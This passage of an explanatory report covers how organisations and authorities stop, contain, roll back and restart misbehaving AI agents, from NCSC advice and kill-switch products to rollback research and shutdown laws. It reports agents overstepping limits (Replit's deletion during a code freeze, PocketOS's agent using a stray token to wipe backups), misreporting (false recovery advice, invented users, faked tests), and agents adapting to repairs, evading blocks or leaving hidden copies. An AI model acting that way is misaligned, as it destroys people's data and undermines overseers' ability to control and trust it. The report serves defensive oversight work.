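The NCSC also advises organisations to separate the computers that run an agent from those that run its model, and from supporting systems. Staff can then cut the connection between them. If everything runs on one computer, an agent that takes control of that computer may also control the means of stopping it. The NCSC warns that agents can find weaknesses in the controls around them, so it recommends several layers of isolation.

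Other parts of the advice mainly limit what an agent can reach, but they also make it faster to stop. The NCSC recommends that networks refuse all connections by default and allow only the necessary ones. If the bakeries' agent may contact only four addresses, for example, staff have only four routes to close. An intermediary program called a proxy can hold each request for a connection outside the agreed list until a person approves it.

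The NCSC describes four levels of network restriction, ranging from an agent that can connect to anything to one that has no outside connections and uses a model running on the organisation's own computers. A purchasing agent could not work at the strictest level because it has to reach suppliers, but an agent that tests dangerous software could. Staff could then stop that agent without another company's help.

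Credentials should expire as soon as is practical. Suppose the payment token in the example lasted only five minutes, and the company had to approve each renewal. If the company refused all renewals from 14:00, the sub-agent would be unable to pay by 14:05, before its next purchase. This would save $10,000 without anyone having to find the sub-agent. The queued $8,000 would still go out, because the payment service had already accepted that payment.

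A proxy can also add the credential to each request, so the agent never holds it. The sub-agent then has no token to copy, and the company can end its access with one change to the proxy. However, all payments, including harmless ones, fail if the proxy fails, and an attacker who takes over the proxy gets all the credentials stored in it.

According to Turner, the NCSC suggests running early experiments during office hours, when more people are available to intervene, and extending them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. It also says each agent should have its own identity, so staff can cut off one agent without affecting the others.

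The advice leaves organisations to decide what "immediately" means. A company could set limits of two minutes for payments and ten for everything else, and use drills to test whether it can meet them. The controls act mainly on systems that the organisation runs or rents. They cannot recall a request that another company has accepted, so the bakeries would still have to contact the payment service and the supplier.

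### Separate entrances for agents

A service provider can also stop agents itself, but often can't tell them apart from people. If a supplier notices a flood of mistaken orders on its website, it may have to choose between accepting them and closing the website to everyone. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues propose agent channels, which isolate agents' traffic from all other traffic to an existing service, such as Airbnb.

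The supplier could let people order through its normal website and give agents a separate web address with its own logins and limits. Suppose it receives 2,000 orders an hour, 400 of them through the agents' address. If a faulty update makes many companies' agents order everything twice, the supplier can close that address for half an hour. This delays about 200 orders, compared with about 1,000 if it stopped all ordering.

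People can also use the website to fix the problem while the agents are suspended. A buyer at the bakeries could log in and cancel the extra flour. If the supplier had blocked the bakeries' entire account, the buyer would have to phone the supplier to cancel it.

Closing the channel is a crude measure if only one agent is misbehaving, because it interrupts every other customer's agents. If the supplier can identify the faulty agent, it should suspend only that agent. The channel is most useful when the supplier cannot quickly identify the faulty agents, or when many fail together.

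The supplier also has to consider at what point in an order it interrupts the agents. If it closes the channel after an agent places an order but before the agent pays, customers may have orders they cannot pay for. It could instead refuse new orders at once and give agents five minutes to finish or cancel those they have started.

Closing a channel can stop only the agents that use it. Some widely used agents already connect in a way that looks like a person using an ordinary browser, so they would remain active after the supplier closed the channel. An agent that finds the channel closed might also try the website, as OpenAI's long-running model tried other routes when blocked. The supplier can encourage agents to use the channel, for example by offering faster service there, but this would not stop an agent whose owner wants to hide it.

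Chan and colleagues also describe certification, in which someone verifies claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how much autonomy it has, and issues a certificate that they can later revoke. They compare this to web browsers, which warn users about websites without a secure connection. If many services admitted only agents with a valid certificate, revoking an agent's certificate would shut it out of all of them, and the bakeries would not need to contact each service.

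This would make the certifier very powerful, and a mistaken revocation would stop an agent everywhere at once. How quickly a revocation takes effect also depends on how often each service checks for it. If the supplier downloads the list of revoked certificates once a day, an agent could keep placing orders there for up to 24 hours. A hold on payments takes effect sooner, so a certificate would be a useful addition to it.

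### What CrowdStrike's kill switch can stop

Security companies have begun to sell controls that they say can stop an agent in several places at once. CrowdStrike, which had advised OpenAI after the July attack, announced an "AI Kill Switch" on 3 November 2026. It is part of Falcon Guardian, a product that monitors companies' AI agents.

CrowdStrike's press release describes a switch that lets an authorised administrator end a rogue agent where it runs, prevent it from restarting and cut off its access to the customer's network. CrowdStrike states that the switch is available now, but writes in the details that it stops agents "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint". The gateway is software through which the customer routes traffic between its agents and their models. An endpoint is a computer that the customer manages, such as a laptop or a server.

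EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that at launch, the switch could block an agent's access to its models through CrowdStrike's own gateway or a connected gateway from another company, while other features were still planned. CrowdStrike's blog post about the launch (2026) similarly describes the switch as a quick way to control access to models and a foundation for coordinated containment.

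| Claimed ability | Status at launch |
|---|---|
| Block access to models through a connected gateway | Available |
| End the agent on the computer where it runs | Planned "soon", with no date |
| Prevent it from starting again on that computer | In the press release, but EconoTimes lists controls on endpoints as still in development |
| Cut off its access to the company's network | In the press release, but not among the working features that EconoTimes describes |
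| Contain it across cloud systems, identities, online applications and browsers | In development |

The two uncertain rows may partly reflect older features. In September, CrowdStrike (2026) announced that Falcon Guardian would let customers decide which types of agent may run on their computers. That could stop an unapproved type from starting again, but it is different from blocking one misbehaving copy of an approved agent. According to the press release, some of the features it discusses are unreleased and may change.

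For the bakeries, the available part would replace the second step of the shutdown. If both agents reach their models through the gateway, an administrator could stop them from making new decisions, but the payment service would still send the queued $8,000 and the token would remain valid. If the sub-agent connects directly from its rented computer to the model provider, the switch would not affect it. A company that buys such a product therefore has to make sure its agents have no other route to a model, including models employees run on their own laptops.

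On 1 September, CrowdStrike's gateway had not yet reached beta testing with selected customers. That month, SiliconANGLE asked an interviewee named Shipley whether the company had a kill switch for rogue agents, and he said it did not, at least not in the form customers might expect. Two months later, the company was selling one. The press release quotes a satisfied customer but gives no measurements of how fast the switch works, how often it fails or how it performs against an agent that tries to avoid it.

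Shipley described another product that would give each agent a unique identity and access that lasts only as long as its task. If it works as he described, it would reduce the number of credentials that still work after an agent is stopped. He acknowledged that the system was not foolproof.

In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga objects that being able to stop an agent doesn't solve the harder problem of knowing which one to stop, in time, and proving afterwards what it did. CrowdStrike could reply that Falcon Guardian addresses this by tracing an agent's instructions to its actions on a computer. But CrowdStrike offers this only for supported types of agent, and it has the same commercial interest in this claim as in its others. Mitiga also sells security services, so Parnes has an interest in stressing detection.

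His objection is weaker if stopping an agent causes little disruption. A company that cannot tell which of three agents is misbehaving could cut off all three and investigate, as long as nothing urgent depends on them. The objection is stronger if the company has thousands of agents, or if agents operate equipment that cannot safely stop.

TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* describes several competing products. Straiker says it can suspend single agents or revoke their access to particular tools and data. Trust3 AI claims its product can stop an agent automatically when the agent's security score falls below a limit.

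### When cloud and network operators have to act together

All of these measures work only if each part of the agent's work has an owner who can be reached and still controls it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) considers the much larger case in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only at extreme cost. No incident so far fits this definition. In the July attack, OpenAI could end the agents' runs once its staff decided to.

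Gruetzemacher would contain such a system by cutting off what it needs to keep operating. He lists five dependencies: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories, and power generation and distribution. Their operators would have to act together, because an AI system that loses one cloud company's computers could keep running on another's.

He distinguishes between two kinds of incident. In an accidental loss of control, no person or AI system intends the harm. For example, many agents might compete for energy or money too fast for people to intervene. For these cases he proposes circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that operators install in advance and can reset quickly, like trading halts on a stock exchange. In an adversarial incident, an AI system deliberately works against human control. Here he proposes measures that people authorise one after another and keep in place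 until they have verified that the threat is gone.

Both kinds of response have three levels of severity:

| Class | Adversarial incident | Accidental incident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI systems against the rogue one | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, points at which a person must approve |
| 1 | Dividing or shutting down networks, denying computing power, an international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks, emergency limits on computing |
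| 2 | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic damage, to prevent an even worse outcome | Shutdowns in several countries, disconnecting infrastructure across borders |

Suppose thousands of companies run purchasing agents on five cloud providers, and the agents start reacting to each other's orders and buy up a region's diesel within minutes. Each provider could have a circuit breaker that pauses all purchasing agents on its cloud when their combined orders exceed ten times the normal rate. If each breaker works 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five work 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Otherwise, agents on at least one cloud keep buying, though pausing those on the other four may still slow the buying considerably.

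The difference between accidental and adversarial incidents is very important in this framework but can be hard to recognise. Gruetzemacher reasons that an accident ends when people break the connection that drives it, while an adversary adapts. OpenAI's agents in July fit neither group well. They apparently had no plan to escape human control, yet they adapted to OpenAI's repairs, so a quick reset was the wrong response. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the two kinds can overlap. Keeping the restrictions in place seems safer until investigators know which kind they are facing.

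The framework leaves out how to detect an incident and verify that it is real. Gruetzemacher argues that the response should still work if these steps work badly, but concedes that some incidents could unfold faster than people can make decisions. A more disruptive cut-off needs better evidence. Suppose that dividing a country's network needlessly would cost $1 billion, and that doing so in a real incident would prevent $20 billion of harm. By the comparison used for alarm thresholds, the probability that the alarm is real has to be above 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%. Real incidents of this size are so rare that, even with a very accurate monitor, fewer than 5% of alarms could be real.

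He also thinks circuit breakers would face little political opposition and are ready to deploy now. This is plausible for the first level, since companies already install kill switches in their own systems and exchanges halt trading. It is much less plausible for automatic cuts to a national network, which he lists under the same heading. Hospitals, banks and the people managing the emergency would lose connections they need.

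Gruetzemacher's list of dependencies applies to a more distant future than the rest of his plan. He says an AI system needs all five to operate worldwide. Today, people build and repair data centres, so a rogue system could spread across many of them without robots, and shutting down robots would not stop it. Cutting off its power or computing would stop it, but small copies might survive on computers with their own electricity. He accepts that a system may survive in a contained state, as long as it can no longer act freely.

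The plan also leaves out relations between countries. If agents move to computers in a country that does not cooperate, other governments can block traffic from there but cannot shut the agents down. Gruetzemacher notes that containing an incident would then require either coordination or violating another country's sovereignty.

Even successful containment could do enormous damage. Gruetzemacher warns that losing digital infrastructure could disrupt supplies of essential goods, and that losing power could affect life-support equipment. He therefore recommends stores of food and medicine, backup power and independent ways to govern during a shutdown. These would reduce the harm from containment, which might make leaders more willing to order it in time. They would also be useful in storms and ordinary cyberattacks.

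Once a system is contained, Gruetzemacher wants operators to remove the threat before they restore any connections. The system could have left inactive copies on other devices, which might restart as soon as the network returned. Finding every copy can be difficult even inside one company that cooperates fully. In July, OpenAI found one more version of its research models six days after shutting down the rest.

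## What can be undone after a stop, and when may the agent run again?

Stopping an agent doesn't reverse what it has already done. After the bakeries stop both agents, the supplier still has their orders and the payment service still holds $8,000.

People can repair an agent's actions in three ways:

- **Restoring** returns something to a saved state, such as yesterday's version of a file.
- **Cancelling** prevents an action from becoming final, as when a bank removes a payment from its queue.
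- **Compensating** offsets a final action with a new one, such as a refund. The original action still happened, and the repair is often incomplete.

The options depend on the type of effect and on what someone recorded before the agent acted.

| Effect | Possible repair | What to record before the action |
|---|---|---|
| Changed or deleted file | Restore the earlier version | A copy of the file, stored where the agent cannot delete it |
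| Changed database | Cancel the change before it is final, or restore the old values | The old values and which records the agent is about to change |
| Message | Cancel it while it is queued; later, delete it if the service allows this, or send a correction | The recipients, the content and a reference number for finding the message again |
| Payment | Cancel it while it is pending; later, ask for a refund | The payee, the amount, the order it pays for and a unique payment number |
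| Disclosed secret | Replace a password or key; for other information, warn the people affected | Which secrets the agent can read, and which services accept them |

Most of these records are useless if they are made after the agent has acted. If an agent overwrites a customer's address, nobody can restore the old one unless the database or the harness has saved it. Disclosure is the hardest effect to repair. A company can replace a stolen password so that the old one no longer works, but it has no similar fix for a patient's leaked medical history.

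### Undoing actions and limiting damage

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *GoEX* that people often find it easier to judge the result of an agent's action than the code that will produce it. Their software lets the agent act first and the user undo the result afterwards. It offers two methods for databases.

In one method, called reversal, a language model writes a second command to undo the first. Suppose an agent halves all the prices in a shop's database. Doubling them would not restore every price, because $4.99 becomes $2.50 after rounding, and doubling that gives $5.00. The software tests each pair of commands on a small database written by the model, but the test would miss this error if all the prices in that database were even numbers of cents.

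The other method, versioning, keeps the change provisional until the user confirms it. If the user rejects the change, the database returns exactly to its previous state, and the price is $4.99 again, but other users may have to wait while the change is pending. For files, the software uses Git, a program that stores earlier versions, but this protects only files in the folder Git tracks.

Other services offer fewer options. The software can save a copy of an email before the agent deletes it, but it cannot recall an email that someone has received. It also keeps a list of which commands reverse which actions. Developers can fill in this list, or the software can let the model guess a reversing command and record whether it worked. Patil and colleagues describe this guessing as allowing the model to be wrong at most once, but one wrong guess could be very expensive if the action was a large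 payment.

For actions that nobody can undo, they propose "damage confinement", which limits the worst possible outcome in advance. A user might accept the risk that an agent sends a pizza to the wrong address, but not let it use a bank account. If the user asks for a Slack message, the software gives the agent only the Slack credentials. It chooses the credentials by looking for the service's name in the user's request. This method is crude, because an instruction not to touch the bank account also contains the word "bank".

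*GoEX* describes a design and does not measure how often its repairs succeed. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues cite it as an example of "rollback infrastructure," which would include tools for undoing an agent's actions and a way for people to request this. They suggest several uses beyond correcting a user's own agent. The operator of a messaging service could withdraw a malicious message that spreads from agent to agent. Two users could also agree that a trade between their agents is void if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other.

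Some actions can already be undone. Banks void fraudulent payments, social media companies take down posts, and databases have long been able to cancel unfinished changes. A general system for undoing agents' actions across many companies remains a proposal.

### How well do newer systems recover?

Several later designs borrow an idea from databases called a saga, in which each step of a long task has a matching action that compensates for it. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM (2025), in which a language model writes these compensating actions when it plans the task. If a step fails, the system carries them out in reverse order. *POLAR* works out a recovery plan before the agent acts, so a person can read the plan before approving the action.

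*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) treats reversible and irreversible actions differently. In its example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. The system makes the reservations immediately because it can cancel them, though the hotel may charge a fee. It holds the email until all the bookings have succeeded. If the flight booking fails, the system cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

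Atomix was tested on simulated customer-service tasks for an online shop, with 30% of the agent's tool calls deliberately made to fail. Using Atomix, the agent finished 17 of 30 tasks (57%) without leaving duplicate or unrepaired effects. With most other recovery methods it finished at most 2, but with one that restored saved states and replayed the work it finished 16, so this test shows no real difference between that method and Atomix. The results also include tasks that the agent would have failed anyway, so they don't measure recovery alone.

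Atomix has a clearer advantage with actions that nobody can reverse. In a separate test, it blocked all 500 emails that should not go out and released all 500 valid ones. This works only if a developer has correctly marked sending an email as irreversible.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also holds back outside effects, but it checks the whole task before releasing them. If an agent reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises it and drafts a message to colleagues, Cordon traces the message back to the log before sending it. It stopped all 45 workflows that would otherwise have broken a rule, while existing defences stopped 14. In five scripted rollbacks, it also passed all 15 checks that work could resume correctly. The rollbacks restored only local data, since Cordon cannot take back a message it has released.

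These results come from the systems' own developers, and other research rarely measures recovery. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found 27 works out of 435 that covered rollback and none that measured recovery. The earlier system AIR is only partly comparable, because its high repair rates leave out most of the code agent's incidents, which were classed as irreversible.

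### Can the agent clean up after itself?

Telling the agent to repair its own work may be the easiest option after a stop, but it is risky, as Trofimov and Novikov (2026) show in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*. They studied recorded runs in which an agent's program failed after making some changes, and the agent then wrote a new program and continued. Nobody caused these failures on purpose.

They confirmed 145 such cases in a sample of 200, and could judge the outcome of 143. In 30 of these, the agent caused further harm while recovering. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, they estimate a rate of 24.6%, with a plausible range from about 16% to 34%. In 20 of the 30 cases, the agent repeated something it had already done. In the others, it deleted the user's data, such as a shopping cart filled before the task began, or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. All 30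 errors remained at the end of the run.

Most of the cases involved older or smaller models and a simulated shopping service, so the rate may differ for the agents companies use today. Trofimov and Novikov also acknowledge that the agent might have made some of the mistakes even without the earlier failure.

A common protection against duplicates is an idempotency key, a unique number attached to each intended action. If a payment service receives the same number twice, it pays only once. But in a small experiment with one model, the agent often gave the same action a new number when it tried again, so the key didn't protect against duplicates. The harness could instead recognise a repeat by its content, but that can block legitimate actions, since two identical flour orders may be a mistake or may be what the bakeries want.

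The stop itself can create the same uncertainty. Suppose the harness sends a payment request and someone ends the session before the reply arrives. The bakeries won't know whether the payment went through, and if they resend the request, they may pay twice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends treating such an action as uncertain until the service provides evidence, so the log needs an "unknown" status as well as "done" and "failed".

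### The flour payment, pending and settled

In the bakeries' shutdown plan, the finance manager puts the $8,000 payment on hold at 14:02. The payment is still pending, so the manager can cancel it. But canceling the payment leaves the order in place. If the supplier delivers the flour, the bakeries may still owe the money, so someone has to cancel the order as well.

Now suppose nobody places the hold, and the payment settles at 14:30. The bakeries have to ask the supplier for compensation. If the supplier takes the flour back but keeps 10% and charges $400 for transport, the bakeries lose $1,200 even though the repair succeeds. The log needs different information in the two cases:

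| Entry | If the payment is pending | If the payment has settled |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Its number, the amount, the payee and the time of the hold | Its number, the amount, the account that received it and the time it settled |
| Deadline | The latest time for cancelling it | The last day for requesting a refund or disputing the payment |
| Order | The order number, and whether the flour has left the warehouse | The order number, the amount delivered and its condition |
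| Authority | Who may cancel the payment | The original instruction and any approvals, to show that the agent bought too much |
| Outcome | Confirmation from both the payment service and the supplier | The refund's own number, the amount and any fees |

The refund needs its own number because people can also make the same repair twice. If the finance manager asks the supplier for a refund while a colleague disputes the payment through the bank, the bakeries might get their money back twice and later have to return half of it.

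### When others have already relied on the action

The mistake is harder to repair once the supplier has acted on the order. The supplier may have hired a lorry, turned away another customer and ordered more flour from a mill. Cancelling the order then moves part of the loss to the supplier, the haulier or the mill, none of whom made the mistake.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that reads the log of completed actions and reverses each action before the ones it depends on. For the flour, it would cancel the lorry before the order the lorry was meant to carry. If a reversal fails, the system reports an error. But it can only reverse actions in its own log, and the bakeries' log does not show what the supplier ordered from the mill.

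Delaying the action avoids some of this. For example, an email that Atomix is still holding hasn't misled anyone, because it hasn't been sent. But Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that other people can see a reservation as soon as the system makes it, and may act on it before the system cancels it. A hotel might turn away another guest, for instance.

Restoring a database causes a similar problem inside one company. Suppose an agent corrupts 200 customer records at noon, and staff restore the previous night's backup at 15:00. The 200 records are correct again, but every order customers placed that day has disappeared. *DART* (2026) tests cases like this, in which recovery must preserve finished work and the later steps that depend on it.

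A more precise repair restores only the records that the agent changed. For each one, the company needs the value before the change, the value the agent wrote and the current value. If the current value is still the agent's, software can safely restore the old value. If a customer has since updated the record, restoring it would erase the update, so a person should decide. This takes longer than restoring the whole backup, but customers don't automatically lose the changes they made in the meantime.

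### Who bears the loss, and who might abuse a refund?

The bakeries would have to cover the $1,200 themselves unless someone else is responsible. They could argue that the deployer sold them a faulty agent, and the deployer could blame the model's developer or the bakeries' vague instructions. An insurer might also pay. These disputes can be harder to settle than the damage is to repair. An agent can also run up losses quickly. Gardhouse and colleagues report that a later version of Anthropic's vending-machine agent, running at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The newspaper could ask for the console back, but the fish seller may well refuse a return.

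Merchants have good reasons to resist easy reversals. Chan and colleagues note that shops cannot predict demand if customers' agents undo orders at very different rates. Governments can step in where the benefits outweigh this drawback. US law, for example, already lets consumers dispute fraudulent credit card payments.

An easy right to reverse an agent's actions can also make people careless. Developers would have less reason to build good oversight layers, and users would have less reason to watch their agents, because whoever runs the rollback system would pay for their mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest offering rollbacks only to users who buy insurance and pay part of each loss.

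Some users could abuse such a right. Suppose a bakery's agent buys $8,000 of flour, and the next day the same flour costs $7,000. If reversal is free, the owner can claim that the agent malfunctioned, get the money back and buy again, saving $1,000. If the price rises instead, the owner keeps the flour. The supplier carries all the risk of a price drop and will probably raise its prices for everyone.

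If the owner had to pay 10% of each reversal, a false claim would cost $800 and save only $200 in this case. But an honest owner whose agent malfunctioned would also pay $800. A fairer system might waive the charge when the log shows that the agent broke a clear instruction, as long as the owner cannot edit the log. Vague instructions would still be a problem, because the owner could claim to have meant something else.

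### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, an agent deleted a live database at SaaStr, a business run by the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. The agent came from Replit, a company whose software builds applications from plain-language instructions. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces posts from both sides.

Lemkin wrote on 18 July that the agent had deleted the database during a code freeze, when he had forbidden changes. When he asked about it, the agent replied that it had acted without permission and had destroyed records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. It also told him that Replit's rollback feature could not restore the database, but he tried it anyway and it worked. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data "manually", which is consistent with him starting the rollback himself.

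Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible. But he said Replit had backups and could restore a whole project with one click. By his account, the agent gave the wrong advice because it did not have access to the right internal documentation. According to NDTV, he also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation into what had happened.

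The two accounts agree on the main facts, that the agent deleted live data and that a working repair existed. They differ mainly in emphasis. Lemkin described an agent that ignored orders and misled him, while Masad presented the incident as a problem with missing barriers and documentation. In a later account closer to Masad's, SaaStr called the lack of separation between development and live data the biggest issue and accepted some of the blame for not having expected it.

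The case also shows why people should not rely on an agent to tell them what they can recover. The same agent had invented 4,000 users and given false test results. If Lemkin had believed its answer, he might have started rebuilding the database by hand, and a later rollback could have erased that work.

Rolling back can destroy evidence as well. The Stack quotes Replit as saying that a rollback also affects "any database changes and AI conversation context". An investigator should copy the conversation and the damaged database before anyone restores the project.

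Masad announced several safeguards within days. Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones, and planned a mode in which users can discuss changes with the agent without letting it make any. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that the separation began as a test feature that sent changes to a development database by default.

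According to Replit's current documentation, users can return a development database to any checkpoint that the agent has created, and a live database to a chosen moment in time. To restore a scheduled backup, users must type the word "restore". Replit keeps the data that the backup replaces, so a mistaken restore can also be reversed, though not quickly, because users need help from its support staff to get that data back.

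Backups help only if the agent cannot delete them too. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, deleted the live database and its backups with a single command. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes rental companies that could not find the bookings of people arriving to collect their cars. According to the founder's account in Raj's *Claude's AI agent goes rogue, deletes firm's entire database in 9 seconds*, the agent found a token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage website addresses, but it also allowed deletion, and the hosting service did not require confirmation. A copy stored with another company under a different credential would have survived.

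### Conditions for restarting

Restoring the data does not make the agent safe to run again. Suppose the bakeries' investigation finds that neither agent could see the other's purchases, so both kept ordering flour that the bakeries already had. Before restarting them, the company could require six things:

| Condition | What it means for the bakeries | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved evidence | Copies of both agents' logs, instructions and memory, and of the payment service's records | Established in security investigations; complete records of agents' decisions are still mostly a proposal |
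| Known cause | An explanation that accounts for all the extra orders | Established; software companies routinely investigate failures |
| Changed permissions | Separate payment tokens, and one spending limit for both agents | Established as access control; automatic limits based on an agent's past behavior are a proposal |
| A test that reproduces the failure | The same purchase, with a simulated supplier and payment service | Established for ordinary software; less settled for agents, whose behavior varies |
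| A responsible approver | The finance director, who signs the decision | Common for important software changes; no general standard for restarting agents |
| Closer monitoring at first | A person approves every payment for two weeks | Gradual release is established; how long to watch an agent is a matter of judgement |

Tallam proposes that the policy engine record every decision in a way that lets investigators detect any later changes to the record. In tests of his prototype, investigators could always reconstruct decisions from these records. Even incomplete evidence can be useful. If one payment is missing from the bakeries' log but the token allowed at most $2,000 per payment, the missing payment was no more than $2,000.

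As with stop drills, a few successful tests are weak evidence of a fix. If the old version made the mistake in 20% of runs, it would still pass ten tests in a row about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). The company should first run the old version to check that the test triggers the failure, because otherwise a pass by the new version doesn't show that the problem was fixed. The company can also look for failures it hasn't seen before, as OpenAI did when it had agents attack its repaired systems before resuming training in October.

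Agents with lasting memory need further checks. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen and colleagues note that one successful attack can prove a weakness, but a repair has to work everywhere the cause could take effect again. If the purchasing agent saved a note that the bakeries always need more flour, the company has to find every copy, including any that the sub-agent turned into a rule. Chen and colleagues found little research on whether such repairs last once an agent starts learning again.

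Sometimes nobody can find the cause, and waiting is expensive because the bakeries still need flour. The company could then restart the main agent without access to payments or email. The agent could compare prices and draft orders, and an employee would check and send each order. If the agent again drafts an order for ten times too much flour, the employee can reject it, and the company will lose only the time spent reading the draft.

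## What does the law require, and who may order a stop?

The bakeries can decide for themselves when to stop and restart their purchasing agent, but for some agents, the law takes part of that decision away from the company. There are three separate legal duties, which public debate about "kill switches" tends to merge. A duty to build requires a company to be able to stop its agent. A duty to use that ability requires it to stop the agent when a certain risk appears, even without an order. A duty to obey requires it to stop the agent when an authority orders it to.

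A law can impose any of these without the others. For example, it may require a company to install a stop button without ever requiring the company to use it, or it may let an authority order a stop that the company has no technical means to carry out.

The duty to use controls may matter most for autonomous systems. In the incidents Perez studied, unused controls on such systems were more common than missing ones. Where a control went unused, a new switch or power would not have been enough.

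Legal authority was seldom what was missing in those incidents, but it is missing much more often when an AI system only produces information for people to act on. Perez's example is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Journalists and researchers documented its errors and racial bias, but neither the courts that heard challenges to it nor anyone else halted it.

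### When an agent falls under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its provisions take effect in stages. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act, but most of its obligations apply only to high-risk systems. An agent is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products, for instance as a safety component, or if its intended use falls into one of eight listed areas, such as education, employment or the administration of justice. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, while the bakeries' purchasing agent is not.

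A general-purpose assistant is harder to classify because its maker may not intend it for any of these areas. If an employer uses one to rank applicants, Article 25 of the Act can make the employer responsible for the maker's duties.

Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its work. An employer that buys a recruiting agent is a deployer even if the agent runs on the seller's computers. The table shows what the Act, as adopted in 2024, would require of the two companies.

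| Subject | Who has the duty | What the Act requires for the recruiting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Provider and employer | The agent records events automatically, and each company keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Provider and employer | The provider builds in a stop button or similar procedure, and the employer assigns competent people to oversee the agent |
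| Suspension (Article 26) | Employer | If it has reason to think the agent endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it suspends use and informs the provider and the authority |
| Corrective action (Article 20) | Provider | If the agent breaks the Act's rules, the provider corrects, withdraws, disables or recalls it |
| Serious incidents (Article 73) | Provider | It reports to the authority within 15 days, or sooner after a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

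The first two rows mainly require building capabilities, while the duties to suspend a system and take corrective action require using them. Keeping logs for six months would be long enough to investigate many incidents that are discovered late. OpenAI, for example, found the Medicare intrusion within 54 days.

The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the eight listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until the duties apply, the Act does not require an employer to suspend a recruiting agent that appears to discriminate, though other laws may.

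The stop button is also loosely defined. Article 14 requires a procedure that halts the system "in a safe state", but Perez points out that the Act rarely specifies what a safe state is, who may order the halt and when, or who is accountable if nobody acts in time. The provider has to document the oversight measures and explain them to its customers before selling the system, so a vague plan could remain in place until someone needs to use it.

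No public authority may shut down an agent directly. National market surveillance authorities, the agencies that enforce product rules, can give a company at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the Act. They can also require changes to a high-risk system that follows all the rules but is still dangerous. The Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system that customers already use, so an authority can eventually end an agent's work. But the deadline of up to three weeks is meant for faulty products, and agents can act much faster than that, as when OpenAI's agents obtained and shared Hugging Face's credentials in 26 minutes.

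Separate rules cover the general-purpose models on which most agents run. The European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, and can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Such an order could stop many agents at once, including harmless ones. Under a voluntary code of practice, model providers also promise to withdraw a model whose risks are unacceptable, but each provider decides for itself what is unacceptable.

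Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act is poorly suited to agents because it assumes that a system has clear boundaries and fairly stable risks once a company deploys it. An agent may encounter new tools and tasks every day. Enforcement is also divided between national authorities and the EU's AI Office, which could delay an intervention. If the recruiting agent discriminates, officials may first have to work out whether the fault lies in the model, the harness or the employer's instructions.

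### Seven binding rules in forty instruments

Perez looked for stopping requirements in forty laws, standards, international agreements and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding one:

| Law | Who acts | Trigger | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Deployers must suspend; authorities may order a withdrawal or recall | A risk or a breach of the rules | The system, or its sale |
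| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency may require a shutdown | Imminent harm to life or body | The system |
| Korea's Framework Act on AI | The science minister may order a company to end a violation | A breach of safety duties, after an investigation | Possibly the service |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developers and providers must act; state agencies may require it | A serious incident | The system |
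| China's measures on generative AI (2023) | Providers must act; regulators may suspend a service | Illegal content, or a refusal to correct it | The content, then the service |
| China's measures on human-like AI (2026) | Providers must act; regulators may stop a service | A major security threat, or a refusal to correct a problem | The service |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Providers must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours | The customer has disabled the labelling of AI-made content | That customer's use |

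Only the EU, Vietnamese and older Korean laws provide a way to stop a running system. The others provide for closing a service or ending someone's right to use it. Either step can leave an agent's work unfinished, as closing one service account can.

According to Perez, none of the seven fully explains how several parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, and when the system may run again. For example, if an authority ordered the bakeries' model provider to shut down its model, the queued flour payment would still go out unless someone also told the payment service. A few laws cover part of this. China's 2026 measures require a provider that responds to a major security threat to store the records, but an investigator would also need records from the services the agent used.

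The proportion of seven in forty makes the law look somewhat weaker than it is. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots that address the same problem, and counting them as one would give seven in 28. Standards and company policies also cannot bind anyone as a law does. Perez excludes laws on particular activities that now involve AI, but authorities can use some of these older powers to stop AI systems. Texas, for example, must suspend, revoke or restrict an automated vehicle's authorisation if the vehicle is unsafe.

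### South Korea's emergency shutdown

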